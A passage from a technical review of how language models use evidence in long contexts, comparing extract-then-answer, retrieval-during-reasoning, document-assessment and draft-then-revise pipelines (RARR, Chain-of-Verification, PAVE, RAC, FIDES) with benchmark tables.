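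To test the role of attention, the researchers blocked attention to the disclosure in every head. This removed 44% to 48% of the disclosure's influence, after they subtracted the near-zero effect of blocking the neutral paragraph in the same place. Blocking only the heads that attended most selectively to the disclosure made no clear difference, so other heads can apparently transmit the same influence. The researchers set aside another control, which blocked an irrelevant passage elsewhere, because its results were so erratic.

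Both routes therefore carry a substantial share of the influence, but the data do not show which carries more. The shares add up to more than 100% because the routes affect each other: a layer that reads from the running summary changes what later layers store for attention, and what they store in turn affects the running summary.

These interventions show how a disclosure affects the judgment in a short document. They do not directly show what goes wrong in a long one. For attention, there is some evidence of weakening with length. A head gives each earlier token a score and divides a fixed total of attention accordingly. If the evidence has score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its share is

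a = eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

Every added token increases the denominator used to calculate the evidence's share of attention. A token that resembles the evidence can take a large part of that share, while a dissimilar one takes little. In the most selective head of the 9B model, the disclosure's share of attention fell from 1.5% at 2,000 tokens to 0.06% at 128,000.

But a smaller share of attention does not prove that attention caused the loss of influence. The researchers copied the selective heads' outputs from a short run into a long one to test whether this would restore the disclosure's influence. The judgment moved by 0.206 on their scale when the short filing contained the disclosure and by 0.184 when it did not, so almost all of the change was unrelated to the disclosure. Liu found that the evidence's share of attention predicted errors much better than length did, but it explained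 only 2% to 10% of the variation when the text contained no rival codes.

The researchers infer that longer documents dilute the running summary, but they have not tested this by changing the summary's capacity. Dilution also cannot be the whole explanation, because the evidence lost influence in Llama-3.1-8B too, which has only ordinary attention and no such summary.

If the disclosure is still stored, that helps explain why the model can quote it. A question about the loan condition gives attention a target, while a question about whether to buy or sell doesn't mention the condition. The tests of quotation and judgment therefore differ in how clearly the prompt points to the passage, as well as in the task. Restating the evidence close to the question can help for the same reason. *Reading Is Not Using*, Du and colleagues, and *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) all found this benefit in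 different forms.

### The same gap in idioms and conversations

*MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on familiar expressions. A prompt might begin with a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, continue with up to 128,000 tokens of neutral filler, and end with "Riley spilled the beans". The model had to decide whether Riley had revealed a secret or dropped some beans. In a separate call, the researchers asked the model which scene the document had described.

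When the models had chosen the wrong meaning without the scene, adding it corrected their reading 80.6% to 100% of the time, and they identified the scene 98.9% to 100% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the widest gap, with 98.9% for the scene and 80.6% for the meaning. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when both questions were in one prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro then identified every scene and chose the right meaning 90% to 92% of the time.

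The gap was small or absent in several of the models, so it is not a general feature of current systems. It also does not require a very long context, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 90% on at least one of the two questions at every tested length above 512 tokens of filler. Some of its errors probably occurred because it strongly favors the phrase's usual meaning, much as models can favor a well-known fact over a document. Adding filler increased both length and distance, so the test cannot separate their effects.

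The gap is wider in conversations, though part of it comes from how it was measured. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who used an AI diary companion for four months, and collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation, for example by planning to relax with the music the companion had recommended. With every earlier conversation in its context, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. In the music example, it wished the user a peaceful moment and named none of the artists.

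A good reply does not need to mention every fact, so the 7.9% figure overstates the problem. Sumida and colleagues therefore also judged whether each reply showed any memory of the topic, and 22.2% did. They repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better on this measure. Giving any of the three models more of the earlier conversations raised its accuracy on direct questions by 32 to 34 points. But the share of replies that showed memory varied by at most 8.2 points and did not rise with the amount of context.

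## Extracting the evidence before answering

When a long context weakens a passage's effect on a judgment, the model can often still state the facts if the prompt asks for them directly. An extract-then-answer pipeline takes advantage of this. The model states the facts first, and the program then places them next to the question. For the PayPal question, it would work like this:

1. A search returns the press release, and the program puts its full text in the context.
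2. The program asks a narrow question about the text: whom does it name as chief executive, and from what date?
3. The model writes a short note: Chriss is leaving, Miller is filling in, and Lores starts on 1 March 2026.
4. The program makes a new call with the user's question, today's date and the note, and the model writes its answer.

The program can include the press release in the new call with the note or leave it out. Either way, a person can read the note, which helps show where an error occurred. If the note names Chriss as the current chief executive, the model misread the release. If the note is right and the answer is still "Yes", the model read the release correctly but didn't use the note.

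### Four workflows on the same filings

In *Reading Is Not Using*, the researchers tested this design on the twelve short company filings from their main experiment. They again measured decision influence, the change in the probability of "sell" when a risk disclosure takes the place of neutral text. The model was the 9-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3.5, and it reached its decision in four ways:

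- **Direct reading.** The model reads the filing and decides in one pass.
- **Extract-then-decide.** The model first answers a question about the specific risk, giving the amounts and the current status. The program puts that answer in front of the decision prompt and leaves the whole filing in the context.
- **Chunk-and-summarize.** The model takes notes on one section at a time, with a limit on their length, and then decides from the combined notes without the filing.
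- **Verbatim repetition.** The program copies the disclosure word for word in front of the decision prompt and leaves the filing in the context.

The table shows the disclosure's influence with the unrelated text placed before or after the filing.

| Workflow | 2,000 tokens, text before | 128,000, before | 2,000, text after | 128,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | +0.032 | +0.004 | +0.025 | +0.001 |
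| Extract-then-decide | +0.126 | +0.085 | +0.113 | +0.055 |
| Chunk-and-summarize | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Verbatim repetition | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.002 | +0.004 |

Extract-then-decide kept 67% of its short-context influence at 128,000 tokens when the unrelated text came first, compared with 12% for direct reading. It kept about 49% when the unrelated text came last. The researchers had predicted that all three alternatives to direct reading would restore the lost influence, but only extract-then-decide did.

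They then put the same disclosures into the companies' complete annual reports. Direct reading gave an influence of −0.004, and extract-then-decide raised it to +0.043, with 11 of the 12 companies moving in the expected direction. The reports were real, but the researchers had written the risk disclosures themselves and removed any passages that contradicted them, so the paper's introduction goes too far in describing these as filings with real disclosures. The researchers report no test of extract-then-decide on disclosures written by companies.

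### How general notes lose a fact

With chunk-and-summarize, the disclosed facts had no influence, even at 2,000 tokens, where the whole filing fit in one chunk. The researchers searched the saved notes for these facts. At 2,000 tokens, none of the 24 sets of notes (twelve companies, two placements of the unrelated text) contained them. At 128,000 tokens, one set had all the facts and two had some. For the complete annual reports, all twelve sets lacked the facts.

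The model had filled its notes with information on revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each section until it ran out of space, often in the middle of a sentence. So the call that made the decision never received the information about the risk. A better decision prompt could not have fixed this, because the failure was in locating the evidence.

The result depends on the tight limit and the general instruction, and the researchers claim it only for this implementation. Summarizing before answering can work well. Kale's pipeline did this and beat the models' own search. There, the model summarized two search results that a program had fetched for the user's question, whereas in the financial test the model took notes without knowing which facts would matter.

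### What the extract needs to contain

In extract-then-decide, the extract is short, answers a question about one risk, sits next to the decision, and is written by the model. To find out which of these properties matter, the researchers placed five different texts in the same position. The table shows the disclosure's influence at 128,000 tokens.

| Text placed before the decision | Unrelated text before | Unrelated text after |
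|---|---|---|
| The model's own extract | +0.085 | +0.055 |
| An extract written by the researchers | +0.088 | +0.056 |
| An extract written by a weaker model | +0.044 | +0.013 |
| The model's own word-for-word copy | +0.047 | +0.018 |
| The program's word-for-word copy | +0.013 | +0.004 |

The researchers' extract worked as well as the model's own, so the model does not have to write the facts down itself. A database or a human analyst could supply them. The weaker model's extracts were less accurate, which would explain their smaller effect. This suggests a drawback of the design, since the next call relies on the extract even when it is wrong or incomplete.

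The last two rows differ in influence even though, if the model copied the passage accurately, both put the same words in front of the decision. The comparison filings, which contain neutral text in place of the disclosure, may explain the difference. The program could copy that neutral text, but a model asked to copy a passage about the risk would find none. It may have written that the filing mentioned no such risk, and that statement could itself make "sell" less likely. The same could happen with extracts, since this model never reported the risk when it was absent. Some of the measured influence may therefore come from the model's reassurance about the neutral filings rather than from the bad news in the others.

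The five texts also differ in wording, length and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one feature. *What Counts as Evidence?* gives some evidence about layout by comparing a plain restatement of the facts with a ledger that sorts the same facts by source. The ledger had an extra effect on Qwen3.5-27B but none on the newer Qwen3.6-27B. A rule for how to use the evidence in the judgment mattered more than the layout.

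Repeating the disclosure inside the filing was not a substitute for an extract either. Four copies at 128,000 tokens together had less than a third of the influence of a single copy at 2,000 tokens.

### More reasoning on the same filing

The researchers also tried giving a model more time to reason. This test used a different model, qwen3.8-max, and a different measure, the model's estimate of each company's chance of default. The table shows how many percentage points the disclosure added to that estimate.

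| Reasoning effort | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.1 | +3.1 |
| Low | +1.9 | +2.2 |
| Extra high | +2.0 | +0.2 |

Reasoning did not restore the influence in the long context, and it reduced the influence in the short one. That reduction may be reasonable, because a model that thinks through a company's finances might conclude that one risk matters less than it first seemed.

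The researchers conclude that the model's use of the disclosure depended on how the workflow was arranged, not on added computation. Their evidence for that contrast is indirect, because they never ran extract-then-decide on qwen3.8-max or the reasoning test on the 9B model.

### Who chooses the question, and how much weight is right

The extraction question named the risk, a particular loan condition or legal settlement, so the model only had to find it in the filing. The experiment therefore does not show that a model would pick out the risk unprompted, and the chunk-and-summarize notes suggest that this model would not.

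How much this matters depends on the task. A user who asks who runs PayPal has already said what to extract, but one who asks whether to sell a company's shares hasn't, and the decisive fact could be anywhere in the filing. An analyst could check every filing against a standard list of questions about debts, lawsuits and major customers. This would catch the usual risks but could miss an unusual one. The researchers did not test this approach.

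A second problem is that extract-then-decide may make the model give the risk too much weight, because putting one fact right before a decision suggests that the fact is important, whether or not it is. At 2,000 tokens, where direct reading already worked, extract-then-decide raised the risk's influence almost fourfold, from 0.032 to 0.126. Under direct reading, the gap between the mildest and the most severe version of a risk was only 0.23.

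But the larger influence could also be an improvement. The same disclosures had an influence of 0.105 on the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 when it read the short filings directly, close to their influence on the smaller model with an extract. Knowing whether the extract makes the model respond more to severe risks than to mild ones would help, but the researchers ran that test only for direct reading.

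*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examined 48 chains of reasoning from models that had read a passage before making a decision. All 48 used the passage to support the recommendation, 25 of them even after pointing out a limit of the evidence. In one case, the model noted that the passage showed a correlation and not a rule, then relied on it to recommend publishing a text after a single proofread. These cases show that a model can recognize weak evidence and still rely on it, but the 48 chains were not a random sample, so they do not show how common this is.

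### Reciting the evidence in a new prompt

Du and colleagues proposed a version that removes the long context before the model solves the problem. The model first recites the relevant material. The program then puts the recited text and the problem in a new, short prompt, and the model answers from that prompt alone.

Extracting the evidence before answering raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of questions from RULER, a test of long-context ability. Both sets required the model to find the answer among many documents.

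| Context length | First set, direct | First set, recited | Second set, direct | Second set, recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 90.4 | 92.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| 32,000 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| 128,000 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 63.2 | 65.4 |

The largest gain was 4.0 points, and the first set did not improve at 128,000 tokens. Escaping the long context also cannot explain all of recitation's benefit, because recitation raised Mistral-7B's score from 70.6% to 76.2% even when no essays were added and the context was short.

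The method depends on accurate recitation, since anything the model omits is unavailable when it answers. Du and colleagues left out RULER results for the open-weight models because these models' failures to locate the evidence made the method score lower than direct answering.

The verbatim repetition in *Reading Is Not Using* was an adaptation of this method, so its small effect is surprising. The most obvious difference is that the adaptation kept the full filing in the context. Du and colleagues had found that accuracy can fall as a prompt grows, even when the evidence is right beside the question. Repeating the evidence next to the question brings the two closer together but doesn't shorten the prompt, whereas moving the evidence to a new prompt without the rest of the filing does both.

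That can only be part of the explanation, because verbatim repetition also failed in filings of 2,000 tokens, and extract-then-decide succeeded with all 128,000 tokens still in place. The tasks may also matter. A mathematics problem specifies what to do with the recited numbers, whereas a request to buy, hold or sell leaves open how much weight to give a loan condition, and copying the paragraph doesn't supply that information. An extract that answers a question about the risk at least identifies which part of the paragraph to consider. Placing the copied disclosure alone in a new prompt would help separate these explanations, but the study did not test this.

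*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) compares direct answering with a pipeline that extracts the evidence before working out the answer, using the same ten retrieved items for both. In 400 tests with GPT-4o-mini, the pipeline was right 78.1% of the time and direct answering 67.3%. When the material grew from 64,000 to 262,000 tokens, the accuracy of direct answering fell 14 points, while the pipeline showed no similar fall. But the extraction step also lost some correct answers, since only direct answering succeeded in 10.5% of the tests.

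The pipeline did no better than direct answering on 45 questions about information that had been updated, which are the closest match to the PayPal case. It got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be chance.

*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes two ways of extracting evidence in an AI search system. The first copied unbroken passages from each page, which preserved the source's wording but could not capture facts spread across a long document or a complex table. The second used a model to gather the scattered facts and rewrite them as one text. This recovered more information, but the benefit to the final answers was more limited. A rewritten extract can misstate its source, and the model still has to reconcile it with extracts from other documents.

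### Pausing the reasoning to add evidence

Some questions need several facts in sequence, and the model cannot know what to extract until it has worked out the earlier ones. One response is to add evidence during the reasoning. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A small classifier marks where one step of the model's reasoning ends and the next begins.
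2. The system scores how uncertain the step is. The score combines the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and whether alternative continuations agree.
3. If a trained policy decides that a search would help, the program stops the model and runs one.
4. The program adds the most relevant retrieved sentences after the reasoning so far and tells the model to continue, using the evidence if it is relevant.

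In one example, the question was who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model generated 1989 with little uncertainty, then generated *Driving Miss Daisy*. The system paused the model to check the film, and again later to look up the director.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. F1 measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

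| Method | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 |
| One search before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Search after every sentence | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| Search at random steps | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| Search at uncertain steps | 71.2 | 1.8 |

The last two rows use the same number of searches, so the 8.5-point gap between them must come from the timing. Timing affects both where the evidence appears in the reasoning and what the system searches for. On another set of questions, the full system found 81.3% of the supporting facts in its top five results, compared with 72.6% for searching after every sentence. Better searches could explain much of the gain, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of better use of the evidence.

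The model also continues from its own earlier reasoning, including any mistakes, and can disregard what the program adds. Adding evidence sometimes did harm. Guo and colleagues attribute 31% of the failures to evidence that arrived while the model was still working out how to approach the question, and 18% to evidence that contradicted already well-grounded reasoning.

### Keeping a store of key facts

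A model can also lose track of a fact it found early in a long run. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Macro Retrieval*, call this problem "Lost in Lengthy Contexts". They trained two small Qwen2.5 models to save each important fact as a labeled entry in a separate store while reasoning. When the model writes its answer, it looks up an entry, the program returns the saved value, and the model continues the answer right after it. For the PayPal question, the model might save "current chief executive: Enrique Lores" and fetch that entry just before writing the name.

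The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, whether the stored facts matched the correct answer, and whether the final answer agreed with those facts.

On MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 24.12% of the questions, compared with 22.30% for ReSearch, a similar system without a store. To test whether the lookups mattered, Feng and colleagues also gave the model all its saved facts at once when it started to answer. It scored 23.38%, so fetching facts one at a time added only 0.74 points, or about 18 of the 2,417 questions. Without the lookups, the model kept more than half of its advantage over ReSearch.

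MuSiQue answers are short, so the lookups have little chance to help. When the researchers joined two or three questions into one task, the store had a clearer advantage over the other systems. The lookups added only one or two model calls per question and less than 10% to the running time.

If the model misreads a page or recalls a name incorrectly and saves the mistake to the store, the lookup places the wrong fact right beside the answer.

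### Judging the documents first

A simpler stage before answering selects the documents the model reads. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied how much work this stage needs. In their basic method, a model scores each retrieved document's relevance from 0 to 5, and the program passes the highest-scoring documents to the call that writes the answer.

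The "single pass" in the title refers to a single round of these judgments, not to single-pass integration, in which one generation does everything. With ten documents, the system makes ten calls to score them and an eleventh to answer, so it is a decoupled pipeline.

The table compares this method with ones that need more computation, using Mistral-7B and up to three documents in the answer prompt. CONFLICTS pairs questions with Google results that may disagree. RAMDocs mixes correct documents with misinformation and with documents about other people or things with the same name. Scores on RAMDocs are low partly because a reply must include every correct answer and none of the listed wrong ones. N is the number of retrieved documents.

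| Method | Model calls | CONFLICTS (%) | RAMDocs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 1 | 56.1 | 16.4 |
| One relevance judgment per document | N + 1 | 63.7 | 19.2 |
| One quality judgment per document | N + 1 | 64.6 | 17.8 |
| Three relevance judgments, averaged | 3N + 1 | 62.4 | 18.4 |
| Three quality judgments, averaged | 3N + 1 | 64.1 | 18.4 |
| Relevance, consistency and conflict roles | 2N + 2 | 65.8 | 18.6 |
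| Vote over three answers | 3 | 56.1 | 16.4 |

One relevance judgment per document produced most or all of the gain. Adding assessors for consistency and conflict gave the best score on CONFLICTS, but the margin was about five of 237 questions, and the same method did slightly worse on RAMDocs. Repeating the judgments rarely changed which documents the program selected.

The relevance judgment reliably improved the average score across five open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters on CONFLICTS, RAMDocs and a set of ordinary Google queries. But with room for five documents, Mistral-7B's accuracy on CONFLICTS fell from 65.8% to 63.7%.

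A small ranking model that reads the question and a passage together can judge relevance in place of a language model. For Mistral-7B with room for five documents, such ranking models did better than the language model's relevance judgment on two of the three benchmarks.

Lee and colleagues traced the gain to the choice of documents. On CONFLICTS, Mistral-7B gained 7.6 points when three documents fit in the prompt, but only 1.3 when ten fit and the program could do little more than reorder them. Putting the selected documents back in their original order did not reduce the gain. The assessment therefore gives the answering call a better selection of documents. But that call still reads them and writes the answer in one generation, so it can ignore the evidence.

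A passage can also be relevant but false, and it still gets the highest score if it directly answers the question. When the researchers mixed in passages that argued for a plausible wrong answer, the relevance judgment raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8%, so the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. When the added passages came from other questions, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 71.4% to 78.2%.

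All of these tests used short answers and at most 20 documents per question. They also left out systems in which several models debate the evidence or search again after judging it, so extra calls may still be worthwhile in those systems.

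## Drafting an answer, then retrieving and revising

A draft-then-revise pipeline searches only after the model has written an answer, so it works on text from any model, including one with no search tool.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), short for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision", introduced the system that later work in this line uses as its reference point.

### The four steps of RARR

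RARR runs these steps, using Google's PaLM model for all the writing:

1. **Ask.** The model reads the draft and writes questions that cover its claims. The program repeats this three times and pools the questions.
2. **Retrieve.** For each question, the program takes five pages from a Google search, and a ranking model picks the most relevant passage of four sentences.
3. **Compare.** The model reads the question, the draft and the passage, writes down the answer that each text implies, and decides whether the two agree.
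4. **Edit.** If they disagree, the model names the words that need changing and rewrites the draft. The program rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the original length.

The program runs steps 3 and 4 on one passage at a time, always using the latest draft. At the end, it attaches up to five passages as a report of the supporting evidence.

One demonstration in the prompts starts with a draft that makes four claims about breathing: the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, it switches about every 45 minutes during sleep, the switching prevents a buildup of mucus, and this is called the nasal cycle. Each claim has a matching question. For the question about how often the nose switches, the retrieved article cites a small 2016 study that found an average of about two hours between switches. The comparison step finds that this disagrees with the draft, and the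 edit changes only the number.

Even in this demonstration, the passage does not support the corrected sentence, which gives two hours as the interval during sleep. The draft made a claim about sleep, but the question left out that detail, and the article's figure is a general average.

### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues measured attribution as the share of sentences that annotators judged to be fully supported by the attached evidence. An editor could get a perfect score by replacing the draft with a retrieved article, so the researchers also measured how much of the draft survived:

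preservation = I × max(1 − d / n, 0)

Here I is 1 if annotators judged that the revision kept the draft's whole intent and 0 otherwise, d is the number of single-character changes between the two texts, and n is the length of the draft.

The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages. Each task had 150 drafts, and all figures are percentages.

| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation |
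|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 |
| PaLM, factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| PaLM, reasoning chains | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| PaLM, reasoning chains | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| LaMDA, conversation | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |
| LaMDA, conversation | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 |

Both editors received the same retrieved evidence, so the differences come from the editing. EFEC often reduced a draft to one sentence, which raises the attribution score because deleting an unsupported claim improves it as much as correcting the claim does. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, uses this comparison to argue that tests of revision should report both the newly supported claims and whether the revision kept the draft's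 supported content.

After RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, and Gao and colleagues thought that much of the possible improvement would come from better searching. Even a fully supported sentence can be false, because its source can be wrong.

### What the separate steps add

The comparison step gives RARR an explicit statement of what the evidence supports, which single-pass integration lacks. When Gao and colleagues removed this step, the model edited the draft for every retrieved passage. On the factual answers, an automatic version of the attribution score fell from 54.9 to 50.6, and the revision's similarity to the draft fell from 89.6 to 82.6. On the reasoning chains, attribution was slightly higher without the step, but similarity fell by 6.5 points.

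In one case from this test, a draft attributed the arrival of a starfish on the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The retrieved passage said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive marine species in general. Without the comparison step, the model changed the cause in the draft to ballast water.

Small edits preserve the correct parts of a draft, but they can leave it inconsistent. One draft said the cartoon character Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand.

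Since each edit follows from one question and one passage, a program can also log what changed and why, which makes mistakes easier to trace. For example, RARR took a correct statement that NBC had aired *In the Heat of the Night* and changed the network to MeTV, after finding a page that invited people to watch the show there. MeTV shows reruns, but the comparison step treated the two networks as a contradiction, and a log of the run would show this. The attached report is less useful for tracing mistakes, because the program chooses its five passages by how well they cover the questions, whether or not they led to an edit.

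### Splitting the work without new evidence

RARR both retrieves evidence and divides the work, so its results do not show how much the division contributes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested the division without any retrieval. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the facts in it, answers those questions from memory, and writes a final version. The researchers compared several ways of answering the checking questions:

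- **Joint.** The model writes the questions and their answers in one generation, with the draft in its context.
- **Two-step.** The model writes the questions with the draft in view, then answers them all in a new prompt that omits the draft.
- **Factored.** The model answers each question in its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers.
- **Factor and revise.** The model answers as in the factored version, and a further call compares each answer with the draft.

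The model was Llama 65B, an early open-weight model, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The two list tasks had 56 and 55 questions, which required lists such as politicians born in a given city. Their scores are the percentage of listed names that were correct. The short-answer score is F1, and the last column gives the percentage of a biography's facts that a reference source supported.

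| Version | Lists, easier | Lists, harder | Short answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |
| Factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, which fits the researchers' explanation that a model repeats errors in its context. But on three of the four tasks, the joint version produced most of the factored version's gain. In the biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. Giving each question its own prompt was not consistently better than answering them together.

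The final lists were also shorter. On the easier task, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, and correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in correct names relatively small, but it is more than a third.

On the same task, about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. This suggests that the model could recognize many of its own mistakes, although a checking question, such as where Michael Bloomberg was born, is easier than naming politicians who were born in New York.

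The wording of the checking questions also mattered. In the factored version, precision on the harder lists was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The researchers saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Even when the draft is hidden, "Is Alex Chriss the chief executive of PayPal?" reveals its answer, while "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?" does not.

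Different wording would not have fixed a stale answer, however, because the model draws its checking answers from the same memory as the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers for this reason and proposes combining it with retrieval.

### Premises and a support score

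Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, moved the draft to a later point. Their system first reads the retrieved text and extracts short factual statements relevant to the question, called premises. It then drafts an answer with a brief rationale from the premises, and a separate prompt scores how well they support it. If a is the draft, s its support score from 0 to 1, and τ a fixed threshold,

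final answer = a if s ≥ τ, and a revised answer if s < τ

This pipeline extracts evidence before answering and revises the answer afterwards. The model writes its first draft from that evidence, so it never has to commit to a closed-book answer. The pipeline makes three calls after retrieval, and a fourth when the score is low.

Huang and colleagues compared this with one-shot answering by the same model, GPT-4o mini, using the same retriever and therefore the same evidence. On 1,000 questions from SQuAD, whose answers are short phrases in a supporting text, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. On 1,000 biomedical questions with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", it rose from 71.2% to 73.3%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

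The two results differ so much that the SQuAD figure needs an explanation beyond better use of evidence. Answer length is one possibility. On 100 SQuAD questions, the researchers compared the full system with a version that scored a draft against the raw text without extracting premises. The full system corrected 23 of that version's 25 errors and introduced one new error. It also cut the median answer from 71 tokens to 2, the same as the median reference answer. The grading accepted answers that matched in meaning, but if it penalized long ones, some of the gain came from shorter answers. Length could matter much less on the biomedical questions, where the final answer is a single label.

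Scoring without premises added only 0.7 points over the baseline on the biomedical questions and 1.2 on SQuAD, so most of the large gain depended on extracting the premises. The experiment didn't test extracting premises and answering from them without scoring or revision, so we can't tell whether those two steps add anything.

### Checking one fact at a time

A sentence can contain both right and wrong claims. *RAC* (Retrieval Augmented Correction; Li and Flanigan, 2025) splits the draft into atomic facts, statements that each make a single claim. When the draft was based on retrieved documents, the model uses those same documents to label each fact as true, false or not mentioned. It corrects only the false ones and then rewrites the draft to match. In a biography of the actor Kang Ji-hwan, the model changed the draft to say that he began his career in musical theatre, not in television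 dramas and films, and kept his date of birth.

When the model drafted from memory, the researchers skipped the labeling step and passed every fact to the correction step. Labeling usually lowered scores for these drafts because they had many errors and it prevented some necessary corrections. In drafts based on documents, most facts were already right, and passing every fact to the correction step introduced new errors. A check that limits editing is therefore most useful when the draft is already good.

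Li and Flanigan compared RAC with the unrevised drafts and with three earlier revisers, which they reran using the same model and the same search engine or documents. CRITIC searches and revises in several rounds, and EVER checks one sentence at a time. The table shows the percentage of facts in biographies that a language model judged to be supported by Wikipedia.

| Reviser | GPT-3.5, draft from memory | GPT-3.5, draft from documents | GPT-4o, from memory | GPT-4o, from documents |
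|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| EVER | 93.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| RAC | 88.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 |

RAC's gain over a draft from memory combines the effect of revising with the effect of having documents. A fairer baseline is an answer written in a single pass from the same documents. With GPT-3.5, the single-pass answer scored 93.4, compared with 88.2 when RAC corrected a draft from memory. Three small open-weight models also did better with a single pass, scoring 90% to 91%, compared with 80% to 83% for the corrected draft. GPT-4o did slightly better with a corrected draft.

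The ranking changed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The three small models scored higher when they drafted from memory and then revised, while the two GPT models scored higher in a single pass. These scores measure how closely an answer's text resembles lists of correct and incorrect answers, so they are a rougher guide to accuracy.

When the draft had already used the documents, RAC improved the biographies by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. RARR lowered GPT-3.5's score by 7.9 points, so the value of revision depends on how often it fixes errors and how often it makes the draft worse, as well as on the quality of the evidence. RAC took 3.9 times as long as an unrevised answer and used three times as many tokens. RARR, which searches separately for each question, took 70 times as long and used 21 times as many tokens. EVER scored as well as or better than RAC on the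 biographies, but in its original form it took 150 times as long as an unrevised answer.

### Better edits or better searches

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, also divided drafts into single facts, but used the facts as search queries instead of RARR's questions. Their system, FIDES, first rewrites each sentence so that it names its subject. For example, it replaces "It" with "Mount Rainier" in "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" so that the search can find a relevant page. The system then retrieves a passage for each fact, edits the draft if the passage and the fact conflict, and groups the evidence by sentence.

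FIDES beat RARR on a combined score for how many sentences the evidence supported and how much of the evidence was useful. Both systems searched with Bing, but they used different queries and found different evidence, and most of FIDES's advantage existed before either system had edited anything. With GPT-3.5 on a set of Google search queries, an automatic score for the support of each sentence started at 0.508 for RARR and 0.665 for FIDES. Editing raised RARR's score three times as much, to 0.556, compared with 0.681 for FIDES.

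Searching with the draft's own statements is more likely to return pages that agree with them, a risk Gao and colleagues had noticed. They tested a draft claiming that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence returned an article that repeated the claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article naming South Carolina. Neither article settles which state leads. For the PayPal question, a search for "Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal" could easily return old articles that confirm it. FIDES would then rate an outdated answer as well supported, because its score measures agreement with the retrieved text.

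Yan and colleagues also report "abnormal editing" in 43.75% of tests with GPT-3.5 as the editor, 35% with Gemini and Llama 2, and 20% with Llama 3. These appear to be percentages of test configurations in which a score fell after editing, not of individual edits. They built another version that used GPT-3.5 to split the drafts and Llama 3 to check and edit them, and it did better overall than versions using a single model. But they chose the two models partly based on the models' results on the same datasets, which biases the comparison in favor of the combination.

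### Does the draft make the model resist correction?

The main objection to this design is that drafting from memory commits the model to an answer before it retrieves any evidence. An editor that sees its own draft might then resist the evidence, as most models did in Jeripity Venkata's tests after stating an answer.

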